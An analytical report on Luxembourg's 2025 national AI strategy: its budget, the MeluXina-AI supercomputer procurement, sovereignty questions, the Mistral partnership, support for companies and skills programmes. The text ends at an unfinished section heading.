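# Luxembourg's 2025 AI Strategy, "Accelerating Digital Sovereignty 2030"

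## Why did Luxembourg write a new AI strategy in 2025?

*Luxembourg's AI Strategy*, which the government published in May 2025, is the country's plan for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. It covers computing power, help for companies, training, the state's own use of AI and the rules for AI. The government wrote it together with strategies for data and quantum technologies (computers and communication links that exploit quantum physics), and gave all three the title "Accelerating Digital Sovereignty 2030". According to the news site Chronicle.lu (2025), three ministers presented the strategies at a press conference on 19 May: Stéphanie Obertin (digitalisation and research), Elisabeth Margue (media and connectivity) and Lex Delles (economy).

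The AI strategy does not define "digital sovereignty". At the launch, Obertin spoke of Luxembourg's ability "to maintain control of its data". On 6 June 2025, three deputies of the opposition Socialist Workers' Party, LSAP (2025), asked how the government would define sovereignty and measure it by 2030. Margue, Obertin and Delles (2025), in *question parlementaire N° 2423*, replied a month later that sovereignty means a state's capacity to exercise autonomous, secure and strategic control over its digital technologies. They named no indicators and wrote that sovereignty would take shape through the actions and projects in the three strategies. This is a weak answer, because the government could finish every project and still not know whether Luxembourg depends less on foreign suppliers than before.

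The government uses the word "sovereign" quite broadly. It counts Luxembourg vendors whose systems run disconnected from outside networks as "sovereign cloud resources", but it also welcomes "hyperscalers", the very large cloud companies, which offer to keep data inside the country. A foreign company that stores data in Luxembourg may satisfy a rule about location, but it still controls the software.

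### The 2019 vision

Luxembourg already had an AI policy. In May 2019 the government had published *Artificial Intelligence: a strategic vision for Luxembourg*, with a foreword by Xavier Bettel, then Prime Minister. It had three ambitions: to be among the most advanced digital societies in the world, to become a data-driven and sustainable economy, and to support "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves individuals and stays under human control. The government then agreed to work on seven focus areas:

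- applied AI, with Luxembourg as a "living laboratory" for testing it
- data
- ethics, privacy and security
- investment and partnerships
- AI in the public sector
- skills and lifelong learning
- international cooperation

These headings covered forty "key actions", none of which had a deadline. Some were fairly specific, such as a new open-data policy or a committee to advise the government on technology and ethics. Many others committed the government only to gathering information, such as studying whether regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision) were feasible, exploring how AI might enter school curricula, and mapping the country's AI companies.

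The sums in the paper are for past funding. The Ministry of the Economy had allocated about €27 million to AI-related projects in 2017 and about €62 million in 2018. The National Research Fund had put about €200 million over five years into research on big data and AI-related topics, a broad category ranging from Parkinson's disease to autonomous systems. The government used these figures to show that it was already committed, and announced no new AI budget.

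The government called its 2019 AI strategy "the first edition of a policy vision" and promised regular updates. A coordination group of ministries, led by the Prime Minister, would assess the strategy regularly, and a committee of experts from science, law, ethics and the humanities would advise on projects. A public consultation was due to begin in the third quarter of 2019 but took place in 2021, and the next strategy came out in 2025. That year the government wrote that it had considered the consultation's results, without reporting what residents had answered or which actions followed from it.

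### The reasons for a revision

The government gives its reasons in the opening part that the three strategies share. New AI tools had rapidly become popular in 2023, when generative AI (programs that produce text or images on request) reached a mass public. Data had grown in importance, and quantum technologies, "less mature but no less fundamental", were gaining momentum. The governing parties had also committed themselves to keeping Luxembourg at the forefront of new technology in their coalition agreement for 2023–2028. Prime Minister Luc Frieden announced the joint initiative in June 2024, according to Margue's account to two parliamentary committees, recorded in the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 5 juin 2025* (2025). At the same meeting, Delles argued on economic grounds that the greatest risk for Luxembourg would be to refuse AI and not invest in mastering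 it.

The 2019 text supports the point about new tools. Its imagined uses are a route-planning app, a search engine for doctors and software that sifts documents for an office worker. It does not mention generative AI or use the word "sovereignty". In 2019 the government's chief example of a good partnership was a joint laboratory with NVIDIA, the American chip company, and it was pleased to have attracted "global tech players". By 2025 sovereignty, meaning control over technology, was in the strategy's title. The official list of reasons hardly explains this change, arguably the largest. The nearest explanation is a remark in the AI strategy about the "growing geopolitical importance" of independent AI capabilities in Europe.

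Others had also been pressing for a new plan. The Chamber of Deputies' December 2024 report on the state budget, by the rapporteur Corinne Cahen, was devoted to AI and included a chapter of recommendations on AI vision and strategy. The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, set up a working group in September 2024 and sent the Ministry of State three drafts between January and April 2025. It presented the resulting thirty recommendations, *LUX AI HUB* (2025), on 20 May, one day after the ministers' press conference. In its full report, the Chamber of Commerce cited an estimate that generative AI could add €6–8 billion to the country's GDP between 2028 and 2034. Google, which sells generative AI tools, commissioned that estimate, so it is more useful as evidence of what businesses were reading than as a forecast.

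### How the 2025 strategy is built

Four ministries prepared the strategies: State, Economy, Digitalisation, and Research and Higher Education. After the common part, each document covers its own subject under the same six "enablers", the government's term for fields of action. The AI strategy has thirty numbered actions: nine on skills, seven on services for companies, five on research, four on international collaboration, three on governance and regulation, and two on infrastructure. These counts don't reflect cost, since one of the two infrastructure actions is the new supercomputer MeluXina-AI.

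Next come chapters on four "high-impact sectors" (public administration, finance, health and culture), and then eleven flagship projects through which the government wants to put the strategy into practice:

- **Public administration:** 4LM, a large language model (LLM) for Luxembourg's legal texts. An LLM is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, summarise and answer questions.
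- **Finance:** an AI Experience Centre where financial firms can try out applications, at the Luxembourg House of Financial Technology.
- **Precision medicine:** tools that match treatments to individual patients, with a focus on cancer and neurodegenerative disease.
- **Labour market:** better data on which skills employers need, for the national employment agency.
- **Education:** a locally hosted database of all school curricula, with a chatbot for teachers.
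- **Mobility:** AI Move 1.0, which joins up scattered transport data to guide public investment.
- **Cybersecurity:** shared intelligence on threats, and affordable protection for small companies.
- **Energy:** near-real-time management of the national energy system.
- **Climate science:** a "digital twin", or detailed computer model, of the region's climate risks.
- **Space:** three calls for company research on avoiding collisions, monitoring satellites and servicing them in orbit.
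- **Cultural heritage:** AI tools and an ethical framework for archives, libraries and museums.

Margue told the deputies that the projects concentrate on fields in which Luxembourg already has some competence, because its resources are limited. But the projects cover eleven fields, which is broad for a concentrated effort, and seven of those fields are outside the four sectors that the government had singled out a few pages earlier.

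This structure keeps much of the 2019 programme, with data as the main exception. The 2019 AI vision gave data its own focus area, even though the Economy Ministry already had a separate data strategy. The Luxembourg government (2025) covered data in a full companion document.

| | 2019 vision | 2025 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Continued** | Luxembourg as a "living laboratory" for applied AI | The same idea, with eleven flagship projects |
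| **Continued** | Support for shared European supercomputers | MeluXina in operation since 2021; MeluXina-AI to follow |
| **Continued** | A study of regulatory sandboxes | A data-protection sandbox since 2024; more planned under the EU's AI Act |
| **Continued** | A map of AI companies and expertise | A 2024 map with 568 entities, from users to investors |
| **Moved to the data strategy** | Open-data policy, data marketplaces, public databases | Central governance of access to public-sector data and its reuse |
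| **New** | – | Sovereignty as a headline aim, LLMs, links with quantum computing, duties under the AI Act |

### Leaving the largest models to others

In both 2019 and 2025, the government acknowledged that Luxembourg's small size limited what it could do in AI. In 2019 it conceded that the country's chances of ground-breaking fundamental research might be limited. Outside finance, it added, "we lack the critical mass" to exploit large datasets as other countries can. In 2025 it wrote that small countries "cannot compete with larger nations capable of making massive investments" in foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers build applications on. The obstacle it cited had changed from data to money, but it still concluded that Luxembourg should apply AI in fields it knows well and leave the biggest models to others.

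Building no foundation models seems right for a country of fewer than 700,000 people, but it is in tension with sovereignty because Luxembourg has to get the models from someone else. The government has partial remedies. It encourages public bodies to prefer open-source models, which anyone may run and modify, as far as possible. It has also joined a European consortium for language technologies, and it wants researchers to develop small models that need little computing power. These measures let Luxembourg decide where a model runs and who sees the data, but it will often still depend on whoever trained the model.

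### Three billion euros, mostly unitemised

The government promises "dedicated and additional budgets" in the common part of the AI strategy, but the strategy gives no total. The Luxembourg government's *État de la Nation 2025* (2025), a summary of Prime Minister Frieden's speech of 13 May, gives a total of about €3 billion from public and private actors for the three strategies together. Delles told the parliamentary committees on 5 June that this sum covers six years and confirmed that private companies would provide part of it, but he did not say how much.

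Delles itemised some of the €3 billion. About €200 million would go to two computers, MeluXina-AI and the quantum machine MeluXina-Q, and €216 million to digital work at the Government IT Centre, which supplies ministries with their systems. Another €57.7 million is for IRIS², a European satellite project. Together these items make up roughly a sixth of the total. For the rest, Delles mentioned running costs, applied research and some of the flagship projects, but gave no amounts. The inclusion of IRIS² is a little surprising, since the summary of Frieden's speech lists it under defence and security. The €3 billion therefore covers digital spending in a wide sense, not just AI.

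Delles said only a small part would appear in the 2026 state budget. The clearest yearly figures are for MeluXina-AI and the Luxembourg AI Factory, a support service for companies and researchers. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2025) put the total investment at €126 million, with €112 million for the MeluXina-AI computer and €14 million for three years of the service. The bill's financial statement, the Luxembourg government's *Fiche financière*, puts the state's share at €60 million: €45.2 million in 2026, €5.2 million in 2027 and €3.2 million a year from 2028 to 2030. The Economy Ministry had reported about as much in AI-related grants for 2018 alone, though it used a looser definition of "AI-related".

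The strategy sets few measurable targets. Only two of its thirty actions include a future date or a number by which they could be judged: MeluXina-AI was to start in mid-2026, and a free online course is to give at least 1% of the population a basic knowledge of AI. Among the flagships, only the climate model has a start date for its own work, with industrial development from 2026. Several actions describe things that already existed. Action 18 consists of a testing environment and a public ranking of bias in LLMs, both of which the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology had already released, and Actions 29 and 30 largely record the country's membership of standards committees and international forums. Elsewhere, the government "will explore" or "will consider" a new funding scheme, much as it had in 2019.

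In April 2025, before the launch, the Greens asked for a parliamentary debate. On 5 June their deputy Joëlle Welfring asked how the strategies would affect the labour market and public finances, and how the government would phase them in. Another deputy, Tom Weidig, doubted the quantum strategy and advised picking one narrow specialism. Margue replied that an interministerial committee on digital policy would monitor all three strategies, together with a High Committee for Digital Transformation that includes trade unions. She described the drafting as genuinely participatory and said the government had consulted the industry federation FEDIL and the Chamber of Commerce.

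In January 2026, the deputy Sven Clement asked why Luxembourg had ranked 57th for "Government Strategy" in the Global AI Index 2025, a ranking of 93 countries by *The Observer*, when it came 27th overall and 14th for talent. He wanted to know whether the government lacked concrete, budgeted plans for research, infrastructure and training, or had simply failed to tell the index's compilers about them. Delles (2026), in *question parlementaire n°3516*, replied that small countries do badly on indicators that depend on absolute volume, and that the index probably did not yet reflect the 2025 strategy. The delay is a plausible explanation, as such rankings use older data. Luxembourg's size does little to explain the low mark for strategy, since the same index ranks the country 14th for talent. Delles himself said the category measures how complete and ambitious a national strategy is, and whether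 the government has published quantifiable commitments. He repeated the figure of €3 billion in public and private funding for data, AI and quantum technologies together, and gave no separate amount for AI.

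## What computing power does the strategy promise, and has it been built?

MeluXina, Luxembourg's national supercomputer since 2021, is part of a European network that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys and funds together with member states. Users anywhere in Europe can apply for time on MeluXina. The Luxembourg government says it processed 35% of all EuroHPC AI projects in 2023. That is a large share for so small a country, although this counts a brief trial the same as months of model training. The share will be hard to keep, because EuroHPC JU has bought more machines since then and is now setting up 19 AI Factories, including one in Luxembourg.

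The strategy's main computing promise is a second machine, MeluXina-AI, designed for AI work. It is meant to run alongside MeluXina at first and eventually replace it.

### A launch date that moved

EuroHPC JU chose Luxembourg as an AI Factory host in December 2024. In its strategy five months later, the government expected EuroHPC JU to run the procurement during 2025 and the computer to start operating in mid-2026.

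The procurement began late. EuroHPC JU opened the call for bids, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “MeluXina-AI”* (2026), on 13 February 2026 and closed it on 25 March. On 22 July, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a contract with E4 Computer Engineering, an Italian company that assembles supercomputers from other firms' parts, and said that installation should start in the autumn. The mid-2026 target had therefore passed before EuroHPC JU announced a supplier. Most of the delay arose before the tender opened, in a phase that EuroHPC JU led, so the Luxembourg government is only partly to blame.

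LuxProvide, the national supercomputing centre that will operate the machine, gives a later launch date, the end of 2026, on its project web page, *MeluXina-AI*. On 15 October, Ries (2026) reported for the broadcaster RTL, in *En neie Super-Computer fir d'KI gëtt gebaut*, that the project was still in preparation. Economy minister Lex Delles said on the same occasion that companies already had a very great need for it. By early December neither LuxProvide nor EuroHPC JU appeared to have announced an opening. A start before the new year looks optimistic, because it would leave only a few months to install and test the system at two sites. Until the new machine opens, the AI Factory, which has been serving companies since April 2025, has to rely on the older MeluXina.

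### What a thousand GPUs amount to

The contract is for 252 nodes (servers) with four GPUs each, or 1,008 in total. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and these are Nvidia GB200s, from the company's Blackwell generation. EuroHPC JU estimates the "AI peak performance" at more than 20 exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, so each GPU would contribute about 20 petaflops (20 million billion).

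The budget for buying, installing and maintaining the system is €80 million, half of it from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. This comes to about €79,000 per GPU, including its share of the servers and storage. LuxProvide adds €32 million for five years of hosting and operation, which explains the €112 million that the Chamber of Deputies gave for the computer. If every GPU ran continuously for those five years, the full cost would be about €2.50 per GPU-hour, but the real figure will be higher because no supercomputer is always busy.

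MeluXina-AI's 20 exaflops can't be compared directly with the rating of JUPITER, the German machine that was Europe's first exascale supercomputer, because the two ratings count different kinds of calculation. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists JUPITER's peak as 1,226 petaflops, or about 1.2 exaflops, but MeluXina-AI will not be sixteen times as powerful.

The difference lies in numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Climate and physics simulations normally use 64 bits, which gives about sixteen significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much less precision, so developers can often store their internal values in eight bits, or even in four, which allow only sixteen different values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process many more of them per second.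 Exaflop ratings for general supercomputers are based on 64-bit calculations. EuroHPC JU did not state the precision behind its figure for MeluXina-AI, but 20 petaflops per chip suggests four-bit numbers, the shortest that Blackwell GPUs handle.

How much more powerful a new supercomputer appears depends heavily on the measure used. LUMI-AI, on order for Finland's AI Factory, should have ten times the AI capacity of the present LUMI supercomputer but not quite double its capacity for conventional high-precision work, according to *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, an announcement by CSC, the Finnish centre that will house it.

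LUMI-AI is also a useful yardstick for size, since EuroHPC JU is buying it under the same programme:

| | MeluXina-AI | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract value** | €80 million | €387.8 million |
| **Planned start** | End of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| **Host countries** | Luxembourg | Finland and five partners |
| **Main contractor** | E4 (Italy) | Bull (France) |
| **Servers** | Dell (US) | Bull (France) |
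| **GPUs** | Nvidia (US) | AMD (US) |

The Finnish machine costs nearly five times as much as MeluXina-AI, though six countries are sharing the half that the EU does not pay. Commercial sites are much larger. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 200,000 GPUs in 2025 by the company's count. MeluXina-AI will have roughly one two-hundredth as many, although most of those in Colossus were of an older type.

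A thousand modern GPUs are enough for a start-up to adapt an existing model to its own data, or for researchers to train a modest one from scratch. They will not narrow the gap between Luxembourg and the companies that build the largest models, but the government has decided to leave those models to others.

### Links to a quantum computer and the cloud

The government wants MeluXina-AI to work with three other kinds of infrastructure. One is MeluXina-Q, a quantum computer that LuxProvide is to connect first to MeluXina and later to MeluXina-AI. Software would then send the few specialised steps of a calculation that suit the quantum computer to that machine, and the rest to ordinary processors. This link remains a plan, since in October 2026 Delles still described both new machines as future projects.

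The second is the sovereign cloud, which is rented computing that keeps data under local control. The Government IT Centre and the financial regulator, the CSSF, were the first customers for the disconnected clouds sold by Luxembourg vendors. MeluXina-AI is to connect to sovereign cloud services, including Clarence. A bank could then train a model on MeluXina-AI and move it to a sovereign cloud for daily use, without sending customer data abroad. The connection matters because EuroHPC JU describes the supercomputer as a place for training, testing and "pre-production" deployment, while LuxProvide describes it as a place for production too. Action 11 of the strategy commits the government to promoting sovereign clouds but sets no budget, date or number of users.

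The third is a group of data centres in the "Tier IV" class, the highest level of protection against failures of power, cooling or connections. The government says Luxembourg has the highest density of them in Europe. LuxConnect manages the ones in Bissen and Bettembourg that will house MeluXina-AI. It grew out of a government decision twenty years ago to invest directly in data centres and fibre. Its director, Paul Konsbrück, told RTL that LuxConnect supplies space, cooling and protection but has no access to its clients' data or computers. Using two sites should allow some work to continue if one fails.

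### Electricity without figures

In the strategy, the government expects AI to bring a "rapid increase" in energy requirements. It proposes more renewable power, better electricity grids and "frugal AI", meaning models that need less computing, memory and energy. It does not estimate how much electricity data centres will use by 2030 or set a limit. One passage describes the national supply as reliable, sustainable and affordable, but also says that Luxembourg will need more renewable energy.

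MeluXina-AI itself probably won't use much electricity, since a machine with about a thousand GPUs should draw a few megawatts at most. The other data centres that the government wants to attract are a larger concern. Konsbrück told RTL that the world's data centres now use as much electricity as a country like Germany, and that Luxembourg will have to keep investing in more of them. Ries adds that demand for computing is growing exponentially even as efficiency rises sharply. If so, frugal AI may slow the growth in electricity use but is unlikely to stop it.

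The strategy promises only an "energy-efficient design" and a "low carbon footprint" for MeluXina-AI. The plans for Finland's LUMI-AI are more concrete. It is to run entirely on renewable power and feed its waste heat into the local district heating network.

### Whose computer is it?

The ministers use "digital sovereignty" to mean control over technology. How far a computer full of American chips provides that control may depend on whether control means being able to run the computer or being able to replace it.

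Luxembourg will have a good deal of control over how the system is run. LuxProvide will operate it on Luxembourg soil and under European law, and can keep each customer's work in an isolated environment. No foreign cloud company will be able to raise prices, read the data or withdraw the service. For a hospital or a bank with confidential records, that probably matters more than who made the chips. But EuroHPC JU will own the machine, so the control is more European than national, and Luxembourg's users will share the capacity with others.

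E4 will depend on Dell and Nvidia for spare parts and software updates, and American export rules could restrict either. The computer would not stop immediately if that happened, but it would become harder to repair. The dependence will be greatest when the machine is old and needs replacing. LuxProvide has estimated the cost of five years of operation, and after that Luxembourg will again need chips from whoever makes the best ones and is allowed to sell them.

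In remarks that Crossroads magazine printed, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral AI, argued for local control, saying that users of AI in critical infrastructure must "hold the keys to turn it on and off". MeluXina-AI meets that standard fairly well. Mensch sells models that customers can run on their own machines, so the standard also suits his business.

Luxembourg is not alone in choosing Nvidia chips. *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (Gibson, 2026) reported that 35 systems with Nvidia technology were in development across the continent. It is therefore unfair to single out Luxembourg, but an interruption in supply would affect most of Europe's public computing at once.

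Some European suppliers argue that this dependence is avoidable. In November, *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* (Stan, 2026) reported a joint plan by the French computer maker Bull and the German cloud company Schwarz Digits, which argue that Europe could supply AI "entirely on its own terms". The plan relies on French-made servers. Both companies would profit if governments believed them, and one of Bull's own orders, the LUMI-AI supercomputer, suggests a more limited conclusion. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that LUMI-AI's cooling and interconnect, the network that joins the processors, will be European, but its chips will come from AMD and its storage from IBM, both American companies.

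So a European buyer can choose European servers today, but even Bull, the most obvious European supplier, bought its GPUs from an American company. EuroHPC JU's tender for Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI named six areas in which the system should outperform existing ones. These included performance for the money, security and energy efficiency, but not European manufacture.

### Buying into Mistral

Controlling a computer gives Luxembourg less independence if the companies that supply its AI models can withdraw them. The government's main response to this risk has been a partnership with Mistral, which Prime Minister Luc Frieden presented at the Nexus Luxembourg technology fair in June 2025, a few weeks after the strategy. The partnership covers health, space and finance, AI in the public sector, joint work with public research institutes, and close cooperation with the Luxembourg Armed Forces.

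By September 2026 the partnership with Mistral AI was costing the state €40 million, mainly for licences and support, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026). This is the same amount as the half of MeluXina-AI's purchase budget that the EU does not cover. On 8 September the Finance Ministry announced that Luxembourg would also invest €10 million in Mistral AI itself, to contribute to greater technological sovereignty.

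Luxembourg's €10 million investment gives it almost no influence over Mistral. It was about a third of one percent of the €3 billion raised in that round, and less than 0.05% of the company's valuation of more than €21 billion. The largest investor in the round was Samsung Electronics of South Korea. Luxembourg's stake is better understood as a gesture of support, with some chance of a profit.

The licences probably do more for sovereignty than the shares. Mistral is subject to EU law, and it publishes some models openly, so a user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever happens to the company. But a partnership centred on one supplier creates a new dependence, even if the supplier is European. If Mistral fell far behind its American and Chinese competitors, Luxembourg would have to choose between weaker tools and non-European ones.

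### A joint European laboratory

On 2 December 2026 Luxembourg joined a much larger attempt to close that gap when it launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, supported by the European Commission. EFAI is a non-profit laboratory that is to publish its research openly. Its founders want it to look beyond today's large language models and do research that pays off too slowly for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. It is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

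In Élysée's launch statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founders promise more than €1 billion for the first phase. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chip company AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries are "planning" to add 100 million GPU-hours a year from public computers.

That much computing would take about 11,400 GPUs running without a break, whereas MeluXina-AI could provide at most 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, even if it did nothing else. An equal one-seventh share would be about 14 million hours, more than the whole machine can deliver. Luxembourg's contribution will therefore have to be small or come partly from elsewhere. Any MeluXina-AI time used for EFAI will also be unavailable to the start-ups and small companies for which EuroHPC JU primarily designed the machine.

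Luxembourg has so far committed to the project but not to a known amount of money or computing time. Each state's exact contribution is still to be settled, according to *IA*, an article in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam. Xavier Buck and Mark Tluszcz, technology entrepreneurs in Luxembourg, want Europe to go further. Weeks before the launch, they signed an appeal by The 54, a coalition of scientists, founders and investors. Paperjam's *Buck et Tluszcz réclament plus d’ambition européenne dans l’IA* reported that the signatories want substantial funds for AI in the EU budget for 2028–2034, lighter rules, and more effort to keep companies in Europe.

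## How are companies and residents to learn to use AI?

In its strategy, the Luxembourg government assumes that most companies using AI will not develop it themselves and will mainly need guidance on the first steps. It therefore offers them an advice service, grants and courses. For residents, it plans basic AI training, new tools for schools and better information about the skills that employers want.

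### The Luxembourg AI Factory

Despite its name, the Luxembourg AI Factory is an advice service. It opened in April 2025, and five organisations run it:

- **LuxProvide** supplies computing time and engineers.
- **Luxinnovation**, the national innovation agency, looks for companies that could benefit from AI and is their first contact.
- **The Luxembourg National Data Service (LNDS)** helps them find and prepare data, and advises on law and ethics.
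- **The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST)** and **the University of Luxembourg** do applied research with companies, open their laboratories to them and help with training.

The central office is at Luxinnovation in Belval, in southern Luxembourg. Its advisers can send a company to one of five hubs. The finance hub is at the Luxembourg House of Financial Technology (LHoFT), the space hub at the Luxembourg Space Agency, the cybersecurity hub at the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity and the green-economy hub at LIST. Technoport, a start-up incubator, covers all other fields.

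Suppose a wholesaler with thirty employees wants software to predict how much stock to order. In Belval, an adviser would assess how ready the firm is for AI, help it choose a realistic goal and draw up a plan. Wholesale has no hub of its own, so the firm would probably go to Technoport next. LNDS could check whether the firm's sales records are good enough to use, advise on any personal information in those records and look for outside data to add. The firm could then build a trial version in a sandbox, a test environment separate from its normal systems, and run it on MeluXina if it needed the computing power.

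The wholesaler's staff could choose from the 140 to 200 training courses a year listed in Luxinnovation's *Luxembourg AI Factory*. Advisers would point the firm to national and European grants. A promotional article, Paperjam's *Make AI your ally with the Luxembourg AI Factory*, advertises co-financing of up to 50%. In the last stage, the firm would get help putting the software into daily use. Its stock forecast would probably run on an ordinary office computer, so the advice matters more to a firm like this than the supercomputer does.

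According to LNDS's *Luxembourg's Digital Future*, the AI Factory focuses particularly on sectors that are not yet mature in their use of AI. The hubs don't fit that aim very well, because four of the five serve specialised fields that the government already promotes, while builders, shops and restaurants share the fifth.

By 30 April 2026 the AI Factory had supported more than 150 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, according to the Luxembourg government's *Lex Delles and Mario Grotz present Luxinnovation's 2025 annual report* (2026). That is a reasonable start, since the partners spent several months deciding what to offer and only presented their full catalogue, which now has 66 services, in December 2025. But the total includes any company that has used at least one service, and the government did not say how many went on to build something. Luxinnovation as a whole supported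 more than 1,000 companies in 2025.

### Small grants and large ones

A small company can start by applying for the AI-focused SME Package, which the government introduced in March 2025 for simple, ready-made solutions. The package covers up to 70% of the cost of a project between €3,000 and €25,000, so at most €17,500.

Fit 4 Digital – AI is for companies that don't yet know what they need. An accredited consultant studies the business, tests whether a few possible uses are feasible and writes a plan with costs, a choice of software and an estimated return. According to the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026), the government has also cut the price of the general Fit 4 Digital audit to €5,000 and pays it in full with a grant. Demand still looks modest. Luxinnovation supported 61 applications in 2025 across four "Fit 4" programmes, of which the AI one was the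 newest. More than a third came from craft businesses, which is encouraging because construction and similar trades are among the hardest to reach with digital programmes.

Much larger sums go to a few technically ambitious projects. In February 2026, nine of them won a total of €11.6 million through the HPC-AI BRIDGES call, which gives start-ups and smaller companies access to MeluXina for AI development. The average award was nearly €1.3 million, more than seventy times the largest possible SME Package.

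Fit 4 Scale, which the strategy promised, began in March 2026 with five start-ups, after a pilot in 2024. The programme, which is also open to companies outside AI, gives them nine months of support preparing for their first large funding round. It does not provide the capital itself, and the European Commission still regards the shortage of private money for later growth as a structural gap.

According to the Commission, €424 million of the €3 billion for the three digital strategies, or about 14%, is newly earmarked for new initiatives, including flagship projects in finance, health, mobility and energy. The ministers' account of the budget did not include this figure. The rest of the €3 billion presumably comes from private companies and from programmes that would have existed anyway.

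### A showroom for banks

The AI Experience Centre, the flagship project for finance, is to offer demonstrations and workshops to banks, insurers and funds at the LHoFT's offices. LuxProvide contributes its engineers and MeluXina. Promising ideas would go to the AI Factory for development, and the centre would later exhibit the results.

The government justifies the project by saying that adoption of AI and similar technologies "remains nascent across many institutions", but the European Commission thinks AI adoption is strongest in sectors such as finance. Both could be right if a few large institutions are well ahead of many small ones.

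Another obstacle is that decisions on AI projects are not always made in Luxembourg, as the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *30 recommandations pour faire du Luxembourg un hub de l'IA* (2025) notes. Staff at the local branch of a foreign bank may like what they see at the LHoFT and still have to use the software that head office has chosen. The Chamber therefore wanted the government to encourage financial groups to base their AI projects in the country.

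### What business had asked for

Many of the Chamber of Commerce's thirty recommendations overlap with the strategy. Both include a "Deep Tech Lab" to turn research into companies, regulatory sandboxes, sovereign computing for sensitive data, and tax relief for individuals who invest in start-ups. The Chamber's drafts may have influenced the strategy somewhat, though several of these ideas were already circulating.

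The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce and the government differ most over how to fund research in companies. The Chamber says that a few large firms do most of it, and proposes a research tax credit and relief on the wage tax that employers withhold for research staff. In its strategy, the government keeps to grants for individual projects and "will consider" calls on set themes with adjusted rates of aid. A tax credit reaches every company that does research without making them compete for funding, but it also subsidizes research they would have done anyway. Grants let the government influence what research gets done, but small firms have to apply for them. The European Commission, citing the OECD, reports that the procedures have historically been the same for small and large companies, which discouraged the small ones. The Chamber therefore has a good case on this point.

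It also complained that AI training is too theoretical. It wanted every course for managers and experienced staff to include a trial project on a problem from the participant's own company, and cited Singapore's apprenticeship programme as a model. The strategy has something similar at LIST, where smaller firms that can't spare staff for long courses learn through joint research projects and mentoring, but it does not make trial projects a general requirement.

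Another recommendation was to promote Luxembourg abroad as a centre for AI, but the government's March 2026 campaign is mainly for people in Luxembourg. The government's *Kickoff of the national campaign on artificial intelligence "AI4LUX"* (2026) presents a website where residents can look up the state's AI projects and their intended benefits.

### How many companies use AI?

The strategy describes the 568 entities on Luxinnovation's 2024 map as "actively utilising AI", which is misleading. The total includes 179 investors and incubators, almost a third of the entries, as well as organisations that could supply data. Even the "AI users" category includes organisations that only plan to use AI. The map is a directory of potential partners and is no measure of how widespread AI use is.

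The European Commission's figures for 2025 are a better guide:

| Share of companies, 2025 | Luxembourg | EU | Luxembourg's own milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Using AI** | 33.6% | 20.0% | 52.1% |
| **Small and medium-sized companies using AI** | 32.8% | 18.9% | – |
| **Large companies using AI** | 58.0% | 55.0% | – |
| **Using cloud services** | 43.7% | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| **Using data analytics** | 38.2% | 39.9% | 68.6% |

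Luxembourg is well ahead of the EU average in business use of AI, almost entirely because of its smaller companies, but it is far short of its own target. The government wants 75% of companies to use AI by 2030, which would take a rise of about eight percentage points a year. The share rose by almost ten points from 2024 to 2025, so the target is not absurd, but the remaining companies will probably be harder to persuade. The AI Factory cannot have contributed much to the 2025 figure, because one year after opening it had only about 150 clients.

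These numbers may also leave out finance, the country's most important industry. Haas (2026) charts AI adoption in *Eléments de cadrage sur l'IA au Luxembourg*, a presentation by the statistics office STATEC, but the total covers only non-financial companies. Haas also found that adoption was rising faster in services than elsewhere.

The weak results for cloud and data analytics are a problem for AI too. A company that doesn't analyse its own data can still subscribe to a chatbot, but it will struggle to build AI into its main business. The gap with the EU in data analytics is widest among large companies, 70% of which use it, against 82% in the EU. This may be partly because many of them are subsidiaries of multinational groups and use systems developed abroad. The European Commission found that the government had introduced no new scheme specifically for cloud use in 2025, and recommends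 extending the aid for smaller companies from basic digital tools to cloud and analytics.

Newer evidence suggests that adoption is still rising. Luxinnovation's *2026 AI and GenIA Survey* (2026) found that adoption was accelerating among 136 companies, but a fifth of them were in information and communication technology, and firms interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Startup Luxembourg's *Luxembourg AI startups and scaleups* counts a record 41 start-ups founded in 2025 that use AI.

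### Creators, practitioners and users

The strategy sorts people into three groups according to the AI skills they need. One group, which it calls "AI Excellence", consists of the creators, who design algorithms and train models. Their main route is a degree at the University of Luxembourg, which offers an AI specialisation in its computer science master's. The government has also made it easier for non-European researchers to stay and work after their studies. The AI Sphere, a university initiative, is meant to connect students and researchers with employers. Its first talent event took place on 18 March 2026, according to Work in Luxembourg's *Activating AI talent in Luxembourg* (2026).

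Practitioners, such as business analysts, project managers, IT support staff and lawyers, use AI in their own field without building it. Their main programme is AI4ALL, which the university runs with LIST and the Digital Learning Hub, a public training centre. Participants take online and classroom modules, first on the basics and then on applications in finance, space, cybersecurity or the green economy.

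Users, the largest group, work with finished tools such as chatbots and need to know how to do so safely. Several public training bodies offer them courses. The general public can take "Elements of AI", a free online course from Finland. Luxembourg has added study groups and webinars to it.

### An easy target

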